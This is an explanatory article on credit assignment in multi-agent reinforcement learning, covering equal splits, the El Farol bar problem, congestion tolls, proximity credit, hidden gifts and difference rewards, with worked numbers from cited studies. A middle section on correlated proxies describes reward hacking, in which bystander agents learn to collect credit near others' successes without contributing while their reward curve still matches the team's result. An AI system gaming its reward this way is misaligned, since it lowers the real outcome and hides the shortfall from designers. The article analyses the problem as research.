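A team reward has the same limit of one half, for a reason unrelated to crowding. Suppose A and B are both worth 10. One robot can reach either site, while the other can reach only A and a third, worthless site. If the first robot is at A and the second is at the worthless site, neither can raise the team's result above 10 by moving alone, although the team would get 20 if the first robot were at B and the second at A.

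Ramaswamy and colleagues show that a little more information resolves the conflict. Each agent compares the best free site it can reach with the best free site in a wider area, which adds the sites within reach of any agent whose place it could take, directly or through a chain of moves. If the best site it can reach is at least as good, the agent is rewarded only for sites it has to itself. Otherwise, Gairing's rule applies. Under this combined rule, the worst equilibrium is as good as under Gairing's rule alone, and the best arrangement is always an equilibrium.

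### Tasks that need several agents

These guarantees fail when agents need each other. Suppose two robots can lift a beam worth 100 together, or each carry a small box worth 1. If both are carrying boxes, neither will switch, because a robot that goes to the beam alone receives nothing. Under an equal split, carrying the boxes is therefore an equilibrium in which the team collects 2 per cent of the best result, and a more valuable beam would make that percentage even lower.

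The beam violates submodularity, the condition that an extra agent adds less when more are present, because the first robot adds nothing and the second adds 100. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) examines projects that need different skills, with each project's value divided in proportion to what each participant adds. Without submodularity, the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee holds again if agents can also change their choices in groups, since two robots that move together would go to the beam. Independent learners don't coordinate this way, so they would have to try the beam at the same time by chance.

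A gathering at one site may therefore be just what the team needs, as long as it is no larger than the task requires.

### The bar problem

In the examples so far, an extra agent contributes nothing where it is, but extra agents often get in the way too. The standard model of this is the El Farol bar problem, introduced by the economist W. Brian Arthur in 1994. People decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. If most of them expect it to be quiet, most of them go, and it is too full.

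Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, turned this into a test of reward rules. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend. A night with x agents is worth

x · e^(−x/6)

which is highest when six attend. Seven nights can therefore make good use of only 42 agents, and nobody can stay at home. Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward from each night. After every week it moves the estimate for the night it attended towards the reward it received. It usually picks nights with high estimates, and its choices become less random over time.

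Wolpert and colleagues compared an equal split of each night's value with a team reward and a difference reward. The difference reward gives an agent the week's total value minus what that total would have been without that agent. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer describe the equal split as a natural but "naive" choice in a companion report, *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

Under an equal split, an agent receives e^(−x/6), so it always does better on a less crowded night.

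| Agents attending | Value of the night | Each agent's equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 2.18 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

A seventh agent receives 0.31 for joining a night, even though its arrival makes that night slightly worse. The agents keep moving to emptier nights until all seven nights have about 24 agents each, four times the ideal number. No agent can then do better by switching, and the whole week is worth about 3.1. In the best arrangement, six agents attend each of six nights and the remaining 132 crowd into the seventh, for a total of 13.2. This arrangement isn't stable when each night's reward is split equally, because any agent on the crowded night would gain by leaving.

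The experiments support this. In a typical run with the equal split, attendance was nearly uniform by week 2,000, and the average weekly value was 3.25, compared with 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with the difference reward. The team reward also led to the best arrangement, but this took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward.

Over 50 runs, results with the equal split got worse as the agents learned. The formula suggests that this happened because attendance evened out. When agents choose at random, some nights are less crowded by chance, and the average week is worth about 3.5. As the agents learn to avoid the fuller nights, the crowds become more equal and the value drops towards 3.1.

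Wolpert and colleagues also ran a version in which only one night has any value, seven times the usual amount. With six attendees, that night would be worth 15.5. If agents choose nights at random, about 24 attend, and the average value is again about 3.5. Under an equal split, every agent has a reason to attend, because any share of that night's value is better than nothing. If all 168 did, the night would be worth less than a billionth of a unit. The equal split did badly in this version regardless of the number of agents, while the team reward did well with small teams.

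The guarantee of one half doesn't apply here, because extra agents lower the value of a crowded night. In the version with seven equal nights, the equal split achieved only about a quarter of the best result. The shares add up to the team's result, so any change that raises every agent's reward also raises the total. But each agent learns by changing its own choices, and one that moves to a less crowded night can gain less than the agents already there lose. Wolpert and Tumer connect this with the tragedy of the commons, in which each person's pursuit of private gain leaves the group worse off.

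### Five heroes in one lane

Agents in larger systems also crowd together when they should spread out, though the reasons are harder to establish. The map in Dota 2 has three lanes, paths that connect the two teams' bases, and a team normally collects resources from all of them. At one stage of OpenAI Five's training, Berner and colleagues noticed that the five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight any opponents who approached. They describe this as a large local minimum that brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other lanes.

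To break the habit, they randomly assigned each hero to some of the lanes in every training game and deducted 0.15 from its reward for each second it spent in a wrong lane. The penalty for seven seconds was slightly larger than the direct penalty for dying, which was 1. A hero received 0.006 for each unit of gold, so it would have had to earn 25 gold per second in the wrong lane to offset the penalty. These are the amounts before team spirit mixed the heroes' rewards.

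Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the lane assignments, found little benefit from them and concluded that they might not have been necessary. The heroes may have learned to spread out without them, or grouping may have been less harmful than it looked. A penalty for gathering can also discourage useful gathering. About 18 minutes into the first game against the world champions, which OpenAI Five won, it killed three opposing heroes in a row, regrouped all its own heroes in the middle lane and estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent.

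The advantage of numbers in a fight is a more plausible cause of the grouping than proximity credit. Five heroes together can kill a lone opponent, which brings gold and experience at once, while the losses from the empty lanes build up slowly. Dota 2 does have a rule similar to proximity credit, since by the usual account heroes near a dying enemy unit split its experience points, and OpenAI's reward included 0.002 for each point a hero gained. But an equal split should discourage five heroes from sharing a lane, because each would get only a fifth of what a lone hero gets there. Both arguments are inferences, as the lane experiment didn't test what caused the grouping.

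### Congestion tolls

A congestion toll charges each agent for the harm its presence does to others, wherever it goes. Unlike a penalty for being in the wrong place, it doesn't require the designer to know in advance which place is right. Economists have long proposed such tolls for busy roads, where each extra car slows down the rest.

In the two-site example with an equal split, an agent that joins another at A receives 5 and reduces the other's reward by 5. A toll of 5 leaves it with nothing, so it prefers the 4 available at B. Once the agents are at different sites, the toll is zero for both. In the bar problem, the seventh agent on a night receives 0.31 and reduces the other six agents' combined reward by 0.34. The toll therefore leaves it with −0.03, which equals the change it makes to the night's value. A difference reward produces the same incentive directly.

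A toll based on other agents' losses would not work when every nearby agent receives the full reward, because a newcomer doesn't reduce the rewards of those already there. Site B still goes unserved, which lowers the team's result but not the reward of any agent at A. The designer would have to set the toll for the second agent at A to the full 10, which requires knowing that one agent was enough. If the site needed two agents, the second would bring the first a reward it couldn't get alone, so the correct toll would be negative.

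Whoever sets the toll may have aims besides reducing crowding. In the 2026 study *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, the bar adjusts its prices as the agents learn, to pursue revenue, sustainability and use of its capacity. The price that brings in the most revenue need not match the harm that crowding does. A designer who trains a team can avoid this conflict, because the toll is only subtracted from a reward and nobody collects it.

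Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, tested a penalty for crowding on a large group of learning agents. Their simulation has 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches: 448 cooperators, which produce a shared resource at a loss to themselves, and 192 defectors, which only consume it. Agents never change type. The resource decays and spreads to neighbouring patches. Each agent has information only about its own patch and the two beside it, and uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay or move one patch left or right. Its reward rises with the amount of resource on its patch and falls by 1/20 for every agent there, including itself.

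Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, they moved towards that neighbour 71 per cent and away from it 8 per cent of the time. Because they brought their production with them, a rich patch became richer and attracted more cooperators. When only the cooperators learned, the total benefit from the resource rose from 2,998 under random movement to 3,066, but the total cost of crowding rose from 352 to 858. Total welfare, the sum of all the agents' payoffs, fell from 2,199 to 1,759. The group did worse than under random movement at every combination of learning rates in which the cooperators learned.

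The toll subtracts 1/20 per unit of time from an agent's reward for each other agent on its patch. An agent that shares a patch with nine others already loses 0.5 to crowding, and the toll subtracts another 0.45, the amount the nine lose because it is there. Zhang and Zhao subtracted the toll only from the reward used for learning and still measured welfare with the original payoffs.

| Which agents learn | Welfare without the toll | Welfare with the toll |
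|---|---|---|
| Both types, at equal rates | 1,977 | 2,203 |
| Both types, cooperators four times as fast | 1,783 | 2,176 |
| Cooperators only | 1,759 | 2,038 |

In Zhang and Zhao's experiments, welfare rose in all ten training runs of each condition. With equal learning rates, the agents ended up about as spread out as if they had been placed at random. In the cooperators-only condition, the toll recovered about 63 per cent of the loss, and considerable clustering remained. Recovery was also partial in a harder case, where cooperators learned 32 times as fast as defectors and welfare rose from 781 to 1,617.

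Random movement is a low standard, however. It gives a welfare of 2,199, so even in the best of these conditions the toll did little more than undo the harm caused by learning. If the agents spread out perfectly evenly, crowding would reduce welfare by 320 instead of 352, and welfare would be about 2,230.

The toll also covers only the direct harm from crowding. It leaves out the production that a cooperator takes away from its old neighbours when it moves, and the resource that each arriving agent uses up and others on the patch could have had. Even with the toll, defectors in the cooperators-only condition had less resource available than under random movement. The omission probably had a limited effect on total welfare, because cooperators produce the same amount wherever they are, and almost all of it gets consumed somewhere. A toll that covered only crowding would leave out much more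 in a search team, where the number of survivors found depends on where the robots go.

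## Spurious co-location: present at a success without causing it

Spurious co-location occurs when an agent is rewarded for being near a success it did not help cause. The agent need not be shirking or getting in anyone's way. In the warehouse, the passer-by is busy carrying a box, but it receives a reward of 1 because two other robots catch a cart 4 metres away. A team reward would also credit the passer-by for that catch, so the two rules seem to make the same mistake on a single occasion, but their effects differ over a whole training run.

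### Credit that averages out

Policy-gradient methods credit an action with whatever reward follows it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this", but notes that the resulting updates are correct on average, though noisy. The reason fits on one line. If a reward R does not depend on the agent's action a in state s, its average contribution to the update is

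E[R ∇θ log π(a | s)] = E[R] · Σₐ π(a | s) ∇θ log π(a | s) = E[R] · ∇θ Σₐ π(a | s) = E[R] · ∇θ 1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so no reward can push all of them up at once.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability 0.8, and a teammate two floors up finds a survivor equally often whichever way the robot turns. With the softmax formula and a step size of 1, a reward of 1 raises the robot's preference for left by 0.2 after a left turn and lowers it by 0.8 after a right turn. Left turns are four times as common, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

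*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), which introduced COMA, uses the same fact to prove that its baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) use it to justify partial reward decoupling in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*. In their factory example, one robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, a second adds car bodies, and a third assembles the cars. The first two can ignore each other's rewards, but neither can ignore the third's. If the first robot breaks down and blocks the second, the first can no longer ignore the second's rewards.

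*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the "spurious positive update" that a redundant agent receives from a shared reward. This description is accurate for a single episode, but across episodes such updates cancel out if the agent's choices make no difference.

Noise can still do damage because training runs are finite. A few early coincidences can raise a policy's probability of choosing a poor action to nearly one, so the agent rarely tries the alternatives. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) therefore redistributes rewards to separate an agent's skill from luck while preserving the original optimal policy.

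### Credit that does not average out

Under proximity credit, a robot's own movement partly determines whether it is rewarded. Suppose the left turn leads to the loading bay where the teammate works, and the right turn leads to an empty corridor outside the reward radius. The teammate succeeds just as often as before, but the robot now receives a reward only after turning left. Each reward raises its preference for left, and there are no longer any rewards after right turns to offset this.

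In a simple example, successes are worth 10 and one worker is already at a busy site. The site succeeds with probability 0.3 per step, with or without a bystander. If the bystander works alone elsewhere, outside the radius, it succeeds with probability 0.1 per step. The average rewards per step are:

| Bystander's choice | Its reward under full payment | Its reward under an equal split | Team's result |
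|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by at the busy site | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Work alone elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under both forms of proximity credit, the bystander receives more reward for standing by than for working elsewhere, although standing by reduces the team's reward by 1 per step. Under a team reward, it receives the amounts in the last column, so working elsewhere gives it more, even though most of that reward comes from successes it had nothing to do with.

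More data helps the bystander learn the right choice under the team reward, but makes it more certain of the wrong one under full payment. By the earlier two-standard-error test, the bystander needs about 204 tries of each choice to learn from the team reward that it should leave, but only about 30 to wrongly conclude under full payment that it should stay. After 10,000 tries of each, the estimated advantage of leaving is 1 ± 0.07 under the team reward, and the estimated advantage of staying is 2 ± 0.05 under full payment.

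Let p be the site's chance of success without the newcomer, Δ the amount the newcomer adds to that chance, and q the newcomer's chance of success alone elsewhere. By joining, the newcomer changes the team's result by (Δ − q)V and its own reward under full payment by (p + Δ − q)V. The error is the difference, pV, which is the value of the successes that would have happened anyway. The incentive to join a site therefore grows with the skill of the workers already there.

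An equal split weakens this incentive as the site fills up. With two workers already there, the bystander would receive 1 whether it stayed or worked elsewhere, and with three it would earn more by leaving. But the split can also drive away an agent that helps. Suppose a fourth robot would raise the site's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, while its chance elsewhere is 0.15. Joining would add 2 to the team's result and working elsewhere would add 1.5, but the robot would earn more elsewhere because its share at the site is only 1.25.

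Once a robot stays inside the radius, credit for its other actions is ordinary noise unless those actions affect the success. A bystander therefore learns consistently from proximity credit where to be, but not what to do there.

Methods that reduce noise don't remove this bias. Partial reward decoupling, for example, aims to maximise the sum of all the agents' rewards. If every nearby agent receives the full reward for a success, the sum is 6 when the bystander stays, because two robots are rewarded for one success, and 4 when it works elsewhere. Decoupling would then help the robots reach the wrong goal with less data. If the nearby agents split the reward equally, the sum equals the team's result, and an agent trained on the sum would correctly choose to leave.

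### When presence is good evidence

A designer might argue that agents near a success usually did help, so rewarding them is usually right. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Target Defense with Multiple Defenders and an Agile Attacker via Residual Policy*, the study behind *ARBoids*. They give a helper reward, half of what the captor receives, to nearby teammates that are "considered to have assisted".

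The assumption is reasonable in this task. A defender must be within 8 metres of the attacker to receive the helper reward, and the simulated attacker steers away from every defender within 15 metres, so every rewarded helper is affecting where the attacker goes. The attacker is faster and turns more sharply than the defenders, so one defender can rarely catch it alone. Being nearby still doesn't guarantee helping, since a badly placed defender could drive the attacker away from a teammate that was about to catch it. A separate reward encourages the defenders to spread out around the attacker, which makes such mistakes less likely.

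Presence is also good evidence that an agent helped when a task needs every agent on site, as when pursuers must fill each cell around an evader, or when bystanders are rare. Suppose 20 robots work in a warehouse, two of them catch a cart, and the other 18 are spread evenly over the floor. If the reward radius covers 1 per cent of the floor, it will contain an average of 0.18 bystanders, so about 92 per cent of the rewards will go to robots that helped.

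That figure describes robots that have not yet trained on the payment. Proximity was an accurate measure then because robots were near the cart only if they were chasing it or by chance. Training gives them a reason to be nearby just to collect the payment. If half of the 18 learn to wait wherever carts tend to break loose, 11 robots receive payment for each catch, and only 18 per cent of the payments go to the two that made it.

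*Correlated Proxies* (2024) examines this problem for rewards in general. It considers a proxy reward that the designer can measure and that correlates with the true reward as long as agents follow some reference policy. It defines reward hacking as following a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

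The bystander example meets this definition. Suppose the reference policy is to choose between the two places at random. The team's result then averages 3.5 per step, and its correlation with the bystander's reward under full payment is about 0.71, which many designers would find reassuring. But a bystander that learns to maximise its reward always stands by, and the team's result falls to 3.

The correlation then rises to 1, because every success now happens at the busy site and gives the bystander a reward of 10. A designer who compared the bystander's reward curve with the team's result curve after training would see perfect agreement and no sign of a problem. To find it, the designer would have to move the bystander elsewhere and measure the team's result again.

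*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* penalises policies for moving away from the reference policy, to maximise a cautious estimate of the true improvement. A strong enough penalty would limit the loss in this example. But it would not lead the bystander to work elsewhere all the time and bring the team's result up to 4, because the bystander would still get more reward for standing by.

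### Contributors who have left

Proximity credit also makes the opposite error, failing to reward agents that contribute from far away or leave before the success. In the warehouse, the scout and the blocker receive nothing for the catch. In Freed and colleagues' factory, a payment radius around the assembly robot might leave out the two robots that supplied its parts. *Less is More* describes a tactic in which one drone climbs to block the evader's escape upwards while the others close in below. The airspace is about 110 metres high, so a drone guarding the top could be beyond the 60-metre limit when a teammate makes the capture.

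A larger radius would include some of these agents. But absent contributors who receive the reward may still not learn what they did to earn it. Malenfant and Richards (2025) study this problem in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a small task in which agents must help each other without being seen. They call it the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

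Two agents move around a 4 × 4 grid that contains two locked doors and one key. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it and can open only its own door, which earns it a reward of 0.5. If both doors are open within 150 steps, both agents receive another 1, wherever they are. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it for the other to pick up. Dropping the key is a hidden gift, because an agent that finds it on the floor can't tell whether its partner has already used it.

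No agent has a reason to keep the key after using it. An agent that drops it can end up with a reward of 1.5 instead of 0.5, so dropping it benefits both the agent and the team. If the agents fail, the likely cause is a problem with learning rather than the incentives.

They did fail. Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms:

- three value-decomposition methods: VDN, QMIX and QTRAN;
- MAPPO and IPPO, two versions of PPO for several agents;
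- COMA;
- MAVEN, which is designed to explore more widely;
- SAF, which lets agents communicate through a shared network;
- a plain policy-gradient method.

Each of the nine methods had a form of memory and was trained in ten runs of 10,000 episodes, with 32 copies of the environment in parallel. All nine ended with a lower rate of joint success than agents that acted at random. With VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. With MAPPO and SAF, they learned to open their own doors but then almost always kept the key.

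One explanation is that dropping the key is often a mistake early in training. An agent that drops it before opening its own door loses an easy reward of 0.5, and one that drops it afterwards gains nothing until its partner has learned to find and use it. Malenfant and Richards suggest that this confused the agents whose learning was shared. They told each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key, so that it could distinguish a useful drop from a premature one. The agents they retested (COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and plain policy gradient) still did worse than chance.

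Giving each agent its own last action as an input did help. Together with its memory, this let an agent keep track of the fact that it had dropped the key until the joint reward arrived. The plain policy-gradient agents then succeeded far more often than chance, though their success rates varied widely. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed.

The 2026 version of the study adds tests that help explain these results. One previous action was enough, and eight or sixteen worked about as well. Shuffling the eight reduced joint success almost to zero, so the agents evidently needed the sequence of events. Success also nearly disappeared when a randomly chosen agent moved first in each episode, so the agents may have depended on a fixed order of play.

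The additional tests also make some of the failures harder to interpret. Malenfant and Richards could not get ordinary Q-learning above 50 per cent success when a single agent only had to find a key and open one door. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN build on Q-learning, so they may have struggled with the delayed reward even without a hidden gift.

The researchers also tried giving each agent an extra reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening its door, and the plain policy-gradient agents learned to cooperate faster. When the agents instead lost reward for every step they held the key after opening the door, they tended to avoid the key altogether. Rewarding the contribution directly helped, but the designer had to know in advance which action was the contribution. In the search of the collapsed building, the equivalent would be to reward a scout for a useful report, which requires a way to tell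 which reports are useful.

Malenfant and Richards attribute the remaining variation to the joint reward depending on the partner's policy, which changes as the partner learns. They add a correction term to the policy gradient to account for this. One version uses the partner's policy, and a simpler version, called self-correction, uses only the agent's own. In runs of 26,000 episodes, agents with and without a correction all reached fairly high success rates, but those with self-correction were the most consistent. LOLA, an earlier method that predicts how a partner will learn, reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable. LOLA requires access to the partner's policy, while self-correction requires a reward that splits into individual and joint parts.

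The experiments support the correction better than the mathematics does. The 2025 derivation replaces the average of the product of ∇θ log π and a value with the product of their averages. But the average of ∇θ log π is zero, for the same reason unrelated rewards cancel out, so this step would make the gradient zero. The 2026 version scales the correction differently and assumes the two agents' policies are statistically independent, which is doubtful for agents that learn together.

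None of these experiments used a payment radius. If the joint reward went only to agents near the second door, an agent that dropped the key and walked away would receive nothing. It would have the wrong incentive as well as a hard learning problem.

### Testing whether an agent caused the reward

If presence is an unreliable sign of contribution, software might test for contribution instead. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, try this to detect lazy agents. Each agent multiplies the team reward by a factor cᵢ, which is 1 if the agent's observations caused the reward and 0 otherwise. The agents then learn separately by Q-learning.

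Their definition of cause comes from the economist Clive Granger. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. But a series can improve predictions of another without influencing it. A robot with a good view of two others closing in on a cart could count as a cause of the catch, because its observations predict the catch very well, even though it does nothing to bring it about.

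Pina and colleagues wrote a simple credit rule for each task. In a hunting game on a 14 × 14 grid, four agents chase two prey, and a capture takes at least two agents. An agent receives credit only if a prey was in its view just before the capture. In Lumberjacks, where cutting down a tree takes one to four agents, an agent must have a tree in view, along with enough agents to fell it. In two battles from the video game StarCraft, an enemy must be within the agent's sight range when a shot lands, though every agent receives the final reward for winning.

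For captures, this rule is proximity credit with a radius equal to the distance the agent can see. An agent that watches a capture receives the full reward, while one that drove the prey towards its teammates before losing sight of it receives nothing. Pina and colleagues prove that learning still converges when agents use the factor. However, the resulting policies suit the adjusted rewards and are not necessarily the best for the team.

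The rule still outperformed separate Q-learning with the plain team reward in all four tasks, averaged over six runs. The difference was largest in Lumberjacks, where agents with the rule eventually matched QMIX, while those without it failed to reach a good score. Agents with the rule also stayed much closer together. Pina and colleagues interpret this as cooperation, since most trees need several agents. They are probably right about this game, but a rule that rewards agents for being near trees and each other would encourage them to gather even if each tree needed only one agent.

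Pina and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer the factor from recordings of successful episodes. It predicts how the observations and rewards will develop, and works out which agents' observations it needs in order to predict the reward. They compared its answers with those of the hand-written rules:

| Task | Agreement | Credit where the rule gave none | No credit where the rule gave it |
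|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting game | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, three against three | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, five against five | 87% | 12% | 1% |

Pina and colleagues treat the rules as the ground truth, but the rules mostly test what was in view. The percentages therefore measure how well the network reproduces a test of nearness, not how well it identifies causes. Most of its errors give credit to agents that the rules would exclude. Pina and colleagues consider these errors fairly harmless because the agent receives the team reward, as it would have without the test. This is true if the errors are unrelated to what the agent does. But if the network more often credits agents that stay near the action, its errors will reward them for staying there.

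They then used the network's outputs in training, in versions of the tasks with fewer targets. When five agents fought a single StarCraft enemy, only two fired under ordinary separate learning, while all five fired when training used the network. This shows that the method gets agents to take part. With only one enemy, though, some of the five may not have been needed, so the idle agents were not necessarily hurting the team's performance. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) continues this approach with agents that learn without any central information, and reports better team performance and more capable individual behaviour.

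A stronger test is to change an agent's action and see what else changes. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) do this with a learned model of the environment. They replace one agent's action with another valid one, hold the state and the other agents' actions fixed, and predict which features of the next state change. A spectator fails this test even if its observations predict the reward well, because changing its action doesn't change where the cart ends up.

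A test that looks only one step ahead would also miss the blocker, since parking across an exit doesn't move the cart at once. Kim and colleagues therefore use the one-step test only to find the features that agents change directly, such as their own positions. A second model estimates how much those features affect what the opponent or the environment does next. In the warehouse, the blocker's action changes its position, which later makes the cart turn back, so this method could detect the blocker's influence from 40 metres away.

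Influence can be useless or harmful, so Kim and colleagues also estimate how much each feature matters to the team's expected return, and they reward agents for changes that score well on both influence and importance. In simulated battles modelled on StarCraft, their agents did better than those trained with existing methods, including against opponents whose strategies they had not met in training. The estimates can only be as accurate as the learned models, which are trained on what the agents actually did. If no robot left the exit unguarded during training, the model would have no examples of what happens when one does.

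## Difference rewards: paying for what would have been lost

Kim and colleagues' test changes one agent's action and looks for effects on the environment. A difference reward makes the same kind of comparison with the team's result. It gives an agent the team's result minus what that result would have been without the agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here z describes what all the agents are doing, z₋ᵢ is everything in z that agent i does not affect, and cᵢ is a fixed default that takes the agent's place. The default can be an ordinary action, such as standing still, or it can remove the agent.

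In the warehouse, where catching the cart is worth 1, removing the passer-by changes nothing, so it receives 0. Without the blocker, the cart would have escaped, so the blocker receives 1, even though it is 40 metres away. The scout also receives 1 if nobody else would have found the cart. No payment radius could produce these rewards, because any radius large enough to include the blocker would also include the passer-by.

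### Alignment without the noise

The proof that difference rewards are aligned takes two lines. Suppose only agent i changes what it does, so that z becomes z′. The second term contains nothing that agent i affects, so it is the same in both cases and cancels:

Dᵢ(z) − Dᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′)

The agent's reward and the team's result change by the same amount, whatever default the designer chooses.

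A team reward is also fully aligned, but it is much noisier than a difference reward. With 100 traffic lights that don't affect each other, the rewards from the other 99 junctions appear in both terms of the difference reward and cancel. Each agent is left with the reward from its own junction, and needs 32 tries of each setting instead of the 3,200 it would need with a team reward. The longer green phase that lowered the city's total by 2 gets a difference reward of −2 when compared with the normal phase. The designer doesn't have to work out how far an action's effects reach, because any rewards it doesn't affect cancel.

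In the two-site example, suppose one agent is already at site A, worth 10. A second agent would add nothing at A and receive 0. At site B, it would raise the team's result from 10 to 14 and receive 4, so it goes to B. It went to A when each agent there received either the full reward or an equal share. The bystander from the previous section would receive 0 per step for standing by at the busy site and 1 for working elsewhere, because the subtraction removes successes that would have happened anyway. Economists use a similar subtraction in the Clarke mechanism, a rule for group decisions.

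In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) tested difference rewards on a beach version of the bar problem. A hundred agents share five sections of beach. Each section has the same value formula as a night at the bar, but the ideal number of agents is seven instead of six. The local reward gives every agent the whole value of its section, so it is full payment with a payment radius of one section.

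As in the bar problem, the best arrangement crowds all the surplus agents into one place. Four sections have seven agents each and the fifth has 72, for a total of about 10.3. If each agent receives its section's full value, this arrangement breaks up, as it did under an equal split at the bar, because each of the 72 receives 0.002 and could get 2.55 by moving. The agents end up 20 to a section, and the total falls to 5.7. Under the difference reward, an agent in the crowd of 72 receives almost exactly 0 and would receive −0.02 as the eighth agent on a good section, so it stays where it is.

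The experiments produced the same ranking. When agents made a single move per episode, full credit did poorly, the team reward did significantly better, and the difference reward did significantly better still. Devlin and colleagues also added hints about where to go, which made learning with difference rewards 23.8 times faster. But the hints directed agents to the best arrangement, with seven in each of four sections and the rest in the middle one, and a designer would seldom know that arrangement in advance.

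### Rovers and points of interest

The best-known experiments with difference rewards use simulated planetary rovers. In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* (2004), Agogino and Tumer had 10 or 30 rovers explore a plane of 115 by 100 units in episodes of 15 steps. Points of interest, each with a value, are scattered over the plane. A rover's observation of a point is worth the point's value divided by the squared distance between them, with distances below 5 units counted as 5. At each step, only the closest rover's observation of each point adds to the team's result.

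They compared three rewards:

- the global result, which is the sum of the closest observations of all the points;
- the rover's own closeness, which is the sum of its own observations, even where a teammate is closer;
- the difference reward, which counts only the points where the rover is closest and, for each, subtracts what the next closest rover would have observed.

Rewarding each rover for its own closeness resembles full payment with a gradual limit, because every rover near a point receives the full value of its own observation even if other rovers are there too.

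Suppose a point is worth 100 and two rovers are 5 and 10 units away. Their observations are worth 100/25 = 4 and 100/100 = 1, which are also their own-closeness rewards. The team's result is 4, so their difference rewards are 3 and 0. If the second rover also moves to 5 units away, its own-closeness reward rises from 1 to 4, but the team's result stays at 4 and the rover's difference reward stays at 0.

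Each rover chose its moves with a small neural network. The network's eight inputs summarised the points and the other rovers in four directions. The rover kept a population of ten such networks. For each episode it copied one, usually the best, made small random changes to the copy and scored it with the reward under test. It then added the copy to the population and deleted the worst network.

With ten rovers and points that stayed in place, rovers trained on the difference reward did best by a wide margin. Rovers rewarded for their own closeness beat those with the global reward early on, but their results then stayed flat and rovers with the other rewards overtook them. The own-closeness reward depends only on the rover's own movements, so a rover soon learns to head for a point. After that, getting better at raising its own reward sometimes lowers the team's result, so further practice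 doesn't help.

In a second test, points lost value each time a rover observed them. The difference reward again did best, and noise hurt the global reward more than before. The third test had 30 rovers and 30 points, which moved to new random places in every episode. The reward for a rover's own closeness did worst. Agogino and Tumer suggest that the rovers and points were so dense that a rover drawn to a valuable point was likely to find other rovers already observing it.

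Agogino and Tumer report that rewards tailored to each agent outperformed the global reward by "up to 600%", but they don't explain how they calculated this figure. It can't be a ratio of final scores in the test with 30 rovers, because their graph of those scores runs only from about 1,100 to 1,450. It might measure the improvement during training or come from another test. The order of the three rewards is better established than the size of the gap.

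### When no single agent is needed

With the third helper on the cart, no single robot is necessary, so all three receive 0. The same happens to two agents at site A. These zeros are correct as incentives, because one of the three robots could leave without harming the team, and the remaining two would then receive 1 each. But while all three are there, none is rewarded for holding on, so two could drift away in the same period of training, and the cart would escape until one of them learned to return.

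The zeros are more misleading as a measure of contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies difference rewards to language models and interprets zero or negative credit as a sign that an agent is redundant or harmful in that run. If two models each supply the correct answer, both get 0, and a designer who removed both because of those scores would lose the answer.

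Adding up the individual rewards doesn't solve this. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to cover landmarks, and rewards each group of agents with the sum of its members' difference rewards. It describes this as a finer signal than it would get by removing the whole group at once. But if a group's two members stand at the same landmark, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the sum is 0 even if the landmark would be uncovered if both were gone.

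### When one agent is not enough

Difference rewards have another problem when a task needs several agents at once. If a table takes three robots to lift, the first to arrive receives 0, because the table stays on the floor with or without it. Zerbel and Tumer point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that the robot was right to try to lift the table, yet it gets no feedback that would help it learn this. A team reward has the same problem.

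The problem gets worse quickly as the number of robots required rises. Suppose each of 12 untrained robots is at a given target 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the target needs three, a robot there finds exactly two others about 9 per cent of the time. If it needs six, the robot finds exactly five others about once in 9,400 visits.

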